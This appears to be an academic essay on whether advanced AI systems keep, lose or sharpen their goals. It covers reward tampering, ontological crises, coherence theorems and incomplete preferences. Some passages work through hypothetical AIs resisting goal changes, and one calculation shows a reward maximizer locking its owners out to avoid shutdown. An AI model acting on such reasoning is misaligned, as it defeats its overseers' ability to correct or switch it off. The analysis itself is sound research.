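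Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal never violates means-rationality, because the agent can pursue the goal properly until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

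A critic discussing *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and has no wish to paint on the second, so according to the paper she is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it.

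The critic's point seems right for anyone who wants the wall to be blue whatever they later want. But even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument gives an AI no reason to drop its goal. Southan says in the same discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the paper doesn't predict what AIs will do.

### When a system would let its goal go

Whether a system resists a change of goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Let V₀ be its present utility function, Vₜ the one it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. A commenter in the discussion compares a system that maximizes the expected value of

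V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

with one that maximizes the expected value of

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Ledger is a system of the V₀ kind. It judges every future by tonne-kilometres, including futures in which it no longer has that goal. The other system judges each moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment, so it has an incentive to rewrite its goal immediately into one that is very easy to satisfy. Another commenter reports that Tom Everitt and colleagues made the same distinction: an agent resists a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

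The reply from goal-content integrity works only if the system's present goal governs changes to its goals. It fails for a system that considers only the immediate results of its actions. If two actions each produce ten paperclips now, such a system is indifferent between them, even if one also replaces its goal of making paperclips with the goal of making cakes. The reply also fails when the change comes from outside, for instance when developers retrain a system that can't stop them, or when the system's decisions about its own design follow a rule separate from its goal.

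The argument from reflection needs a rule of this last kind, such as "drop any goal that you can't justify". Training might produce such a rule or a builder might write it in, so the rule would have the same origins as the system's goals. Suppose the system can't justify the rule either. If it drops the rule first, it no longer has any reason to drop its goals. If it exempts the rule, it still holds one standard that it can't justify, and it is hard to see why it couldn't exempt a goal as well. A system might drop all its goals and then the rule if it examined the rule last, but greater intelligence alone wouldn't lead it to use that order.

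People who stop believing that life has a point don't always lose their goals. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes being depressed for two weeks after realising that the universe has no built-in meaning. The commenter then concluded that people care about things simply because their genes and brains make them care, and found this good enough. This is one person's account, and other people do fall into lasting despair, but it fits Hume's view that a desire can move someone to act without first being justified.

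### The Lebowski theorem

The AI researcher Joscha Bach joked that no superintelligence will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. As an argument for purposelessness, it has four premises:

1. The system's final goal is to receive a high reward signal.
2. Tampering with the signal is easier than doing the work that is meant to earn it.
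3. The system will take the easiest way to a high signal.
4. Once the signal is at its maximum, the system will have nothing left to do.

*The Lebowski Theorem* illustrates the argument with a dispute. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AIs that receive positive reinforcement when people's faces, voices and body language show happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence which valued smiles might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. A believer in the Lebowski theorem expects the AI to do something much easier, such as sending its own cameras pictures of smiling faces or raising the number in memory that counts the smiles.

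Whether it would do so depends on whether it wants the signal or the state of the world that the signal is supposed to measure. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will ever win. It keeps a running count in memory and could increase this count without playing. But it predicts that it would win fewer games if it spent its time doing this, so it rejects the option and protects the count from tampering. If its utility were the number in memory, increasing that number directly would be a very good plan. Similarly, Ledger would gain nothing by forging cargo records, because forged records don't move cargo.

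The essay's imagined defender of the Lebowski theorem asks why a system should care about winning real games when its developers reward it for what the counter shows. This defender also sees a contradiction in the usual worries about AI. If developers can teach a machine what winning at chess means so firmly that it rejects every form of cheating, they should also be able to teach it not to endanger anyone. If they can't, the machine seems at least as likely to tamper with its reward as to cause a catastrophe. The other side answers that developers will have many chances to get the goal wrong, and that a single failure could be enough for a catastrophe.

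Neither side shows that training would make a system want the reward signal itself. One commenter on the essay expects it to want something merely correlated with reward, and imagines a universe full of chessboards piled high with nanoscale pieces. Like Omohundro's machine, such a system would have no use for a high signal. The theorem assumes that the final goal is reward, so it applies to only one kind of superintelligence.

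### Would a system with maximum reward be idle?

If a system does want its reward signal, tampering with the signal may well be easier than doing the intended work. But another commenter asks whether words like "bother" and "harder" assume a lazy AI. A reward maximizer that doesn't also want to save effort would tamper with its signal only because this gives it more reward, and it would take on a much harder task if that gave it even more.

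Keeping the signal high could be such a task. Suppose the system can receive at most 1 unit of reward a day and has already set its signal to that level. Each day there is a 1 percent chance that the owners will notice and switch it off. If it does nothing, it can expect 100 units in total. If it instead gives up the first day's reward to secure its power supply and lock the owners out, the risk falls to 0.01 percent a day from the second day. It would have a 99 percent chance of surviving the first day and could then expect 10,000 units, so this plan is worth 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900 units.

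The result changes if the system is very short-sighted. If each day's reward counts only half as much as the previous day's, sitting idle is worth 1.98 units and guarding the reward signal only 0.99, so the system would stay idle until someone switched it off. A system that cared equally about every day would guard its signal, and a commenter suggests that it could build another AI to do this for it.

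Both systems have a purpose, since they rank futures by how much reward each contains. The short-sighted one is idle only because idleness ranks highest. If someone disconnected its reward signal and offered to restore it in return for work, it might start working.

A system that judges each moment by the goal it has at that moment can set its utility function to the highest possible number for every outcome. Every action is then equally good, which is the formal counterpart of having no goal, so the system has no reason to guard anything. Before the change, it might take precautions against being switched off if that would still count as zero, but it doesn't need to if "every outcome" includes being switched off. The reward argument can therefore lead to a system having no purpose, but only if the system aims to be satisfied regardless of what satisfies it. Neither Ledger nor Omohundro's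 chess machine has that aim.

### Goals that turn out to refer to nothing

A system can want a state of the world and later discover that no such state is possible. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and learns that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks that any goal based on our current understanding of the world could turn out to be undefined in this way. The argument can be set out as follows:

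1. A system's goal refers to things in its present picture of the world.
2. Better science will replace this picture with one that doesn't contain those things.
3. The goal will then no longer rank any outcomes.
4. The system will have no other source of preferences.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate what its actions will do. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms at all. Dai imagines a household robot that collects spare change and divides the world into everyday objects. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The utility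 function expects a list of objects with shapes and colours, receives something else, and the program crashes.

Tegmark thinks that, of the goals we can now program, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as entropy or the computing capacity of the universe, are certain to stay well defined. Totschnig doubts even these. The metre, for instance, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and these terms depend on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone today had to carry out a goal that mentions phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. That person could read the goal as its writers understood it, which would make it impossible to achieve, or as its writers would have meant it if they had known modern chemistry, which would leave that person a great deal to decide.

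Totschnig also asks, borrowing from the philosopher Steve Petersen, whether clip-shaped objects would still count as paperclips after a superintelligence had used up all the paper and all the people. The question is hard, but most comparisons between outcomes don't depend on the answer. A world with a million clips in ordinary offices still has more paperclips than a world with none. In cases like this, better understanding makes a definite goal vague but doesn't eliminate it.

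### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

An AI's goal could still rank outcomes after the AI discovers that the things it values aren't fundamental, because that discovery doesn't mean they don't exist. A commenter on Dai's post remarks that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Dai's robot could go on collecting coins if it could work out which arrangements of particles are coins.

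de Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function across. Let U assign a number to each state in the old model. The method looks for a function φ that matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with probabilities. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states that φ matches it to. To choose φ, the method also needs a function that translates old states into new ones. It takes a state in one model, translates it into the other, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the result back. It then measures how far this prediction is from the one that the first model makes directly. It does this in both directions, compares what the two models predict the agent will sense, and picks the pair of functions with the smallest total mismatch.

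De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. That run matched the new middle place to the old second and third places with probabilities of about 0.503 and 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the translated function would have given the new second place a value of 1, the middle place 0.503 and every other place 0, which isn't quite the old goal but is just as definite.

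The method works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc. The search also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and another way of measuring mismatch might favour a different translation. The old goal doesn't determine which measure to use, so a system needs another standard to choose one.

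Dai raises the possibility that no translation of human values into the terms of physics is acceptable. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, so they would want a principled translation. But evolution put human world models together haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to translate them, in which case nihilism might be justified. A commenter replies that the problem seems to have too many solutions rather than too few. Even if Dai is right, only a system that rejects arbitrary translations would be left without a goal, since any other system could pick one and act on it.

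### Goals about things that don't exist

Tegmark's AI, which aims to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven, can't translate its goal into its new model of the world, because nothing in that model corresponds to a soul. It can still apply the original goal, but if there are no souls, the number that reach heaven is zero whatever it does. If the AI is certain that souls don't exist, all its actions therefore rank equally and it has no purpose.

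If the AI has even a slight doubt that souls are unreal, it will carry on as before. All its actions would be equally good if there were no souls, so, as in Ross's argument, that possibility doesn't affect its choice, and it acts as if souls exist. A careful reasoner rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero to anything, so this kind of maximizer might go on promoting church attendance forever. But if its utility function were undefined for worlds without souls, its behaviour would depend on how its program handled them.

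An AI could also give up a goal because it concludes that there is already an infinite amount of what it seeks. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* suggests that a paperclip maximizer might conclude that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips. No action could then increase the total, and the AI would stop. Whether it stopped would depend on how it compared infinite totals. For example, it could have reason to continue if it counted only the paperclips it made itself.

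The premise that the system has no other source of preferences fits a system with a single goal better than it fits people. Dai thinks that people have never really translated their values into physics. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and use physics formulas only where these help. Dai considers loss of faith in God a mild crisis at most, because the rest of the believer's worldview stays in place. Steward, which cares about customers and crews, could lose one of these concerns and still have the other. Ledger cares only about tonne-kilometres, so it would have no preferences left if that concept turned out to make no sense.

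Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises* that any AI able to do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, because radical discoveries require radical changes in how it understands the world. This would rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. It also suggests that a superintelligence wouldn't be as fragile as Dai's robot. An AI that learned its way up to superintelligence would already have replaced its picture of the world many times, so it would have needed some way to keep acting through those changes, even if they altered its goals.

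*Ontological Crisis* lists several possible results of such a crisis. An AI might lose all ability to understand the world and become harmless, or re-evaluate its preferences and become dangerous. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines Tegmark's challenge as one of four criticisms of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Häggström finds all four far from conclusive, but thinks they are a reason for caution about any prediction based on those theses.

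### Whether purposelessness would last

A system that became purposeless might be unable to reason its way back to having a purpose. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) argues that an agent can learn new beliefs by itself, but a new desire must either derive from one it already has or come from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

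Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive if it can direct behaviour in many different contexts. They argue that a machine can't derive productive desires from non-productive ones, however much it improves itself. Their example is AlphaZero, a superhuman board-game program made by the AI company DeepMind. On their view, AlphaZero couldn't suddenly turn into an agent with plans for the wider world, although people could build such an agent on purpose.

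A desire to win at Go may not have to stay unproductive. Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off. If its goal is about games in the real world, the same desire can direct new actions as the program learns about electricity, people and off switches. No amount of learning will have this effect if its goal is only about positions on an abstract board. So whether improvement can make a desire productive may depend on what the desire was originally about.

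This objection doesn't apply to a system with no desires, because it has none that learning could put to new uses. Such a system also has no reason to improve itself or to look for a goal. If Jebari and Lundborg are right about where desires come from, its own reasoning would never give it a purpose.

But the argument covers only changes that come from within the system. An owner could install a goal, or a copying error could introduce a slight preference, and even the slightest preference directs everything a perfect maximizer does. A system with a goal usually has reason to prevent such changes, while a purposeless one has none. If Relay's owners gave it Ledger's utility function, it would do nothing to stop them, but it would then have a reason to resist if they tried to remove the function.

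## Arguments that reasoning makes goals more definite

Many writers on AI expect a superintelligence to move towards complete goals. They think a capable system that starts out like Steward, with many comparisons left open, will find reasons to settle them and end up as a maximizer, or as near to one as its computing power allows. They usually argue that a system that chooses in any other way will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return.

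### Omohundro's self-improving system

Omohundro made this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and in a short talk about that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considers a system that has a goal and can change its own software. A good change improves the system's performance for the rest of its existence, but a change that accidentally alters its goal does damage for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything. It also has reason to state its goal clearly, because its builders may have buried the goal in complicated code and its future versions will keep rewriting themselves.

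Stating the goal means deciding how to handle conflicts within it. A machine built to play both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much each game matters. Omohundro expects it to do so with a utility function. He argues that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

Rivals in a market or an ecosystem put pressure only on the weaknesses they are already exploiting. A system that inspects its own design can look for every possible weakness, including ones nobody has found. Omohundro thinks it will have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

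### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known mathematical result behind this expectation is the theorem by which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences over gambles. It has four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
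3. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C to a gamble that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is large enough.

Suppose a captain would rather arrive early than on time, and rather arrive on time than lose the ship. Continuity requires the captain to accept some risk of losing the ship, perhaps one in a billion, in order to arrive early.

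The theorem proves that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. It doesn't prove that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything, or that intelligent agents will obey the axioms. Supporters of the axioms argue for those claims with money pumps.

### A money pump

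Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to replace any of these with one it prefers. It holds A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The system accepts each offer because it prefers what it is getting. It now holds A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

A system with circular preferences can also waste its own resources without a trader exploiting it. Omohundro describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, wasting time and energy.

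The system can stop the losses by giving up any one of its three preferences, but the argument doesn't show which one it should give up. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) makes this point with pizza toppings. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings would avoid paying for a series of trades that left it with the topping it started with.

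An AI with this cycle would also see a drawback to removing it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers such an AI designing a successor without the cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying for something worse.

A system with cyclic preferences is incoherent more than indefinite, since it has an answer for each pair of options but the answers can't be combined into a single ranking. An argument that reasoning makes goals more definite would have to show that a system loses something by having gaps, where it has no answer for some pairs.

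### Trading across a gap

Steward, which gives customers a weight between 30 and 70 percent and crews the rest, can lose something in this way. Suppose option A is longer shore leave, which scores 4 for customers and 9 for crews. Option A+ is the same leave with better food on board, and scores 4 and 10. Option B is cheaper freight, which scores 10 and 2. A+ is better than A at every weight. But A+ beats B by 8.2 to 4.4 when customers get 30 percent, and B beats A+ by 7.6 to 5.8 when they get 70 percent, so Steward can't rank A+ against B. It can't rank A against B either.

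Suppose Steward has planned for A+. Someone proposes B instead, and Steward agrees, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Someone then proposes A, and Steward agrees again, since it doesn't prefer B to A. It now has the leave without the better food, although it could have kept both.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses trades like these in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The system with the cycle preferred what it got in each swap, whereas Steward's preferences never required it to accept either of these trades. Thornley therefore proposes preventing the loss with a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Once Steward has given up A+ for B, the rule forbids it to take A, so it keeps B and has lost nothing by its own standards.

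Thornley proves that the rule never forces a system to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: the system's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step. Suppose the rule forbids X because X is worse than Y, an option the system turned down earlier, and the only alternative, Z, is even worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than Y. Both remaining options are then worse than one the system could have had, so a system that looked ahead would never have reached this step. A system that can't look ahead may still do badly, but Thornley blames that on its lack of knowledge, not on the gaps in its preferences.

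### How the rule changes conduct

The rule doesn't complete the ranking. If Steward faced a choice between A and B with no history behind it, it could still take either. But over a long series of decisions, the rule can make Steward behave more and more like a system with fixed weights.

Suppose Steward must decide whether to grant shore leave on two routes. On the Hamburg route, crews would gain 12 points from leave and customers would lose 6. On the Singapore route, crews would gain 6 and customers would lose 12. Steward's range of weights settles neither choice. If Steward refuses leave at Hamburg and grants it at Singapore, crews gain 6 and customers lose 12. If it did the reverse, crews would gain 12 and customers would lose only 6, which is better for both. So if Steward knows about both decisions beforehand and applies the rule to whole plans, then once it has refused leave at Hamburg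 it must also refuse it at Singapore. After hundreds of decisions of similar size, it would trade off customers' interests against crews' at a nearly constant rate. An observer could estimate that rate and predict Steward well, even though Steward's goal never included it and another system with the same goal might have settled on a different one.

This may help explain why Thornley and Bales disagree. Thornley asks whether advanced AI will really choose by maximizing expected utility, and thinks money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences. Bales asks only how to model its behaviour, and suspects, without developing the point, that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

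### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley went through the "coherence theorems" that people usually cite and found that none of them shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley's main target is the claim that the theorems do show this, which had circulated among AI safety writers for about fifteen years. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote of a large family of theorems to this effect.

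Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem or the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. "Dutch book" arguments do describe bets that guarantee a loss, but only for an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because under it a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to an earlier paper, from 2007, in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

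In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a related but weaker argument for continuity. The last three assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so if an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences, those arguments don't apply to it.

In the comments on Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic offered a theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves can take the agent's money and return it to where it started, its preferences contain no cycle of three. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles. The critic agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. They ended up agreeing about what the theorems say but disagreeing about whether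 earlier authors had made a serious error by leaving an assumption unstated. Another commenter called the essay's title plainly wrong and said Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other possible arguments of this kind.

*AI prediction case study 5*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, questions whether most AIs would turn themselves into maximizers, but it too misreads the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as showing that all other agents are exploitable.

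The case for continuity has a further weakness. Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 percent or one in a trillion. This looks excessive, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, and it might simply regard the disaster as infinitely bad. Violating continuity also needn't make a goal vague. A system that always put the number of lives saved first, and used tonne-kilometres only to break ties, would rank every pair of outcomes, yet no ordinary utility function would represent its choices among gambles.

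### Does any behaviour maximize a utility function?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that we would learn almost nothing from the conclusion of the coherence argument even if it were true. Even a robot that twitches on the floor maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action. Define U(h, a) as 1 if a is what the robot would do after h, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximizes U. The same construction works for every possible system, so learning that a superintelligence maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour.

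The same trick can make the choices of a money pump's victim look consistent. Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple back. Perhaps it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. If so, it spent three pennies and got what it wanted each time. Bales concludes that an argument from utility theory can predict behaviour only if we add some knowledge of what AI systems will care about.

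*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says that it misses a connection between coherence and pursuing goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains one such connection. A system's behaviour comes from internal preferences, which can conflict even if some invented utility function fits the behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the time together, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off once they stop arguing.

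Grace's example of a conflicted machine is an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows visits only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the original membership. If the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and money, but weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it has reason to change, even though one could invent a utility function that favours this sequence.

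Grace also thinks that a system with inconsistent preferences about money or clicks will probably come to pursue money or clicks more consistently, and is unlikely to start pursuing one exact series of twitches instead. It will also waste less effort undoing its own work, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Shah's observation that every behaviour is logically possible doesn't refute Grace's argument, which is about what is likely.

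Grace guesses that a creature with no preference about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will end up valuing a red ball at about twelve. The creature's initial attitude seems to be a gap in its preferences, because making the offer slightly better doesn't produce a preference. The creature could follow Thornley's rule and avoid losses without settling on twelve. But if it traded balls often, the rule would keep it close to whatever price its early trades implied.

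### The cost of consistency

A system that could remove all its inconsistencies might still decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't usually lose money repeatedly to blatant exploitation. A maximizer wouldn't accept even these small losses, but a system that isn't yet a maximizer has no reason to share that standard.

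Bales adds that a merely theoretical loss does no harm. To run a money pump, someone must know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. Anyone in that position could often use threats, false information or a superior knowledge of the stock market instead, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Removing cycles also takes effort that could go into understanding the stock market. Company boards show how little cyclic preferences can matter. Three directors who each have a consistent ranking can, by majority vote, prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but many boards in ruthless markets still decide by majority vote.

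Greater intelligence may make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms while humans break them in various ways, possibly because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

Full rationality also takes computation. Omohundro's later slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), state that it takes too much, and describe "rationally-shaped" minds instead. A rational designer picks, from all the systems that fit within given limits on time and memory, the one with the highest expected utility for the designer. With very tight limits, the best available system may only respond to stimuli. On this model, the designer has a complete utility function, but the chosen system may not have one.

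Armstrong and colleagues also think that a system might refuse to become a maximizer out of caution. A maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that doesn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by writing the function too early, and the damage would grow as the system became more powerful. Steward would make this mistake if it fixed its weights at 50 percent and left out the people near its ports, whom it would have come to care about after more thought.

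### Artificial agents with incomplete preferences

Where AI systems do have complete rankings, those rankings may come from how developers built the systems rather than from the systems' own reasoning. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that people often identify two options as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, while AI agents never do. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, find the two equally good or be unable to rank them, and a system that learns from the choice can't distinguish these cases. Developers commonly use such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each possible answer a score. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so they can't represent two options as incommensurable.

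*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds that a fully rational person can look less than fully rational if the procedure requires them to state a preference between options that aren't comparable. For a person with several competing utilities, the paper proposes dropping the completeness requirement and representing payoffs as lists of numbers.

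Some researchers want to build AI systems with gaps in their preferences, to make them easier to switch off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Given six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. An agent that can rank every pair of possible futures will nearly always have one of these preferences, because exact ties are rare. An agent that compares only futures of the same length needn't have either, because being switched off makes its future shorter. Researchers have trained simple agents of this kind, which performed almost optimally in small grid-based test worlds.

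Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. If so, developers may have a reason to fill the gaps in a system's preferences, whether or not the system would fill them itself. Success in a grid world shows that an agent can have a large gap in its preferences and still be competent at a simple task. Such a gap might not survive in a system that could inspect and rewrite its own preferences.

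### Compression and simple goals

Richard Ngo offers another argument, which doesn't depend on exploitation. More intelligent systems tend to compress their representations, the internal forms in which they store what they know. Newton, for instance, replaced separate rules for falling apples and orbiting moons with a single law. Ngo suggests that a system's goals are among its representations and will become simpler too. The simplest goals are ones like making as many copies as possible of some tiny pattern, so systems' goals may converge on something similar as they become more intelligent. Ngo allows that the tendency to compress might not hold at very high levels of intelligence.

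One critic replies that compression applies to beliefs about the world, not to goals. The critic argues that when a system acquires a better theory, it restates its goal in the new terms as faithfully as it can, and nothing makes the restated goal simpler. Ngo answers that beliefs and goals can't be cleanly separated. For a person, having a goal is often much like having a deep-rooted belief that something would be good, and Ngo's own mind tries to simplify moral goals in roughly the way it simplifies beliefs.

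A harder objection to answer is that more intelligent creatures also represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled paramecium's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. A leading mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Each goal may have a shorter description in the more intelligent mind, but the whole collection of goals grows, because richer concepts make both simple and complicated new goals available.

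Even if goals become simpler, they may not become more definite, because a short goal like "Be kind" can leave most comparisons open. Steward could simplify its goal by replacing its concern for customers and crews with concern for one measurable quantity, such as their combined income. It would then no longer need weights, and the gap in its goal would close. But if it shortened its goal to "run the company decently", the goal would be just as vague as before.

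### Where the pressure remains

None of these arguments gives Relay a reason to acquire a goal. It has no preferences that could conflict, and losing its money to a trader would not be worse by its own standards. Its owners would mind the loss, and Grace notes that makers in their position have reason to alter such a system themselves. Ledger already ranks every outcome, so it can improve only its estimates and planning.

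The pressure acts on systems like Steward, which have preferences and can change them. It pushes them strongly to remove cycles from their preferences and to handle the same trade-off the same way from day to day. It pushes them much less to fill gaps, and Bales's considerations suggest that its strength depends on how often a situation arises and whether anyone is there to exploit it. Steward has reason to price freight consistently because it does so every hour in front of competitors, but it has almost no reason to work out how it would rank gravel ships in a world without customers.

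A defender of the maximizer view could reply that a superintelligence may rewrite itself thousands of times, so that even a weak pressure adds up, and that it will stop only when it finds nothing left to repair. This reply is stronger if superintelligence comes from rapid self-modification than if firms gradually train new systems for their own purposes. But a version of Steward that follows Thornley's rule may have nothing to repair. As long as it can foresee the trades it will meet, it would find gaps in its preferences, but none that cause losses.

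## The case for a middle range of goal definiteness

Thornley's rule shows how a system could keep gaps in its goals without losing anything, but it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to have such gaps. Other writers offer reasons, some based on how people and machines learn and others on the limits of computation.

### Abilities without a fixed goal in charge

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions a common assumption in arguments about AI, that an advanced AI will have a "wrapper", an outermost process with one fixed final goal that decides which skills to use and when. Nostalgebraist objects that human minds don't work this way. People developed language, arithmetic and long-range planning as general tools, which they use for changing aims. Someone may use the same planning skills to get a degree at twenty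 and to overthrow a government at fifty. If human abilities could develop without a fixed final goal, perhaps an AI's could too.

Training rewards conduct, and different goals can produce the same conduct. This weakens the objection that training AI systems against a fixed score should favour systems whose goal is whatever the score measures. Suppose a system learns in a simulator to take a ship from Rotterdam to Singapore by way of Gibraltar and Suez. One version has the goal of reaching Singapore from the start and works out the route. Another version's goal is Gibraltar when it is in Rotterdam, Suez when it is at Gibraltar, and Singapore when it is at Suez. Both score perfectly. They behave differently only if the canal closes, when the first looks for a way round Africa and the second still heads for Suez.

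Developers who want a reliable system will close the canal in some training runs, which gives the first version an advantage. The more surprises training contains, the harder it is to do well with a separate aim for each situation. Even so, the first version needs to have Singapore as its goal only until the ship arrives. If the next voyage is to Santos, training favours skill at pursuing whichever destination comes up, which is close to what nostalgebraist describes.

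Perhaps people have had a fixed goal all along, such as happiness, and pursue degrees and revolutions only as means to it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers this explanation of Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story who comes to value good cheer over money. He answers that such a goal is too vague to help, and quotes Aristotle's remark that it seems a platitude to call happiness the chief good. A goal that fits both a miser's life and a generous one doesn't determine which is better, so a mind with only this goal would still be in the middle range.

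A more serious reply is that a system with changing aims might eventually adopt a fixed final goal, which it would then usually have reason to keep. Suppose each such system has a 1 percent chance of doing this each year and none ever changes back. After a century, about 37 percent (0.99^100) would still have changing aims, and after five centuries less than 1 percent would.

The calculation assumes that the system does nothing to lower the risk. But Steward's openness to revision is part of its present goal, and it can foresee that a fixed goal would end this openness. So it has the same kind of reason to prevent that change as Ledger has to stay as it is. The reply is stronger against a system that has many aims and no view about what its future aims should be.

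### Goals learned in familiar situations

Ngo's cup on the table is a goal that gives no guidance once circumstances become strange. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo also explains why an AI's goals might be like this. An agent can have goals only in terms of the concepts it possesses, and it learns these concepts from the situations it meets. Suppose developers reward a system every time it solves a maths problem. In training it can only think, so it never has a chance to seize more computers. It might learn to want problems solved by any means, or to want to solve them by thinking, because both goals would earn the same rewards. Ngo adds that an AI may need common sense about what people mean to follow their instructions well.

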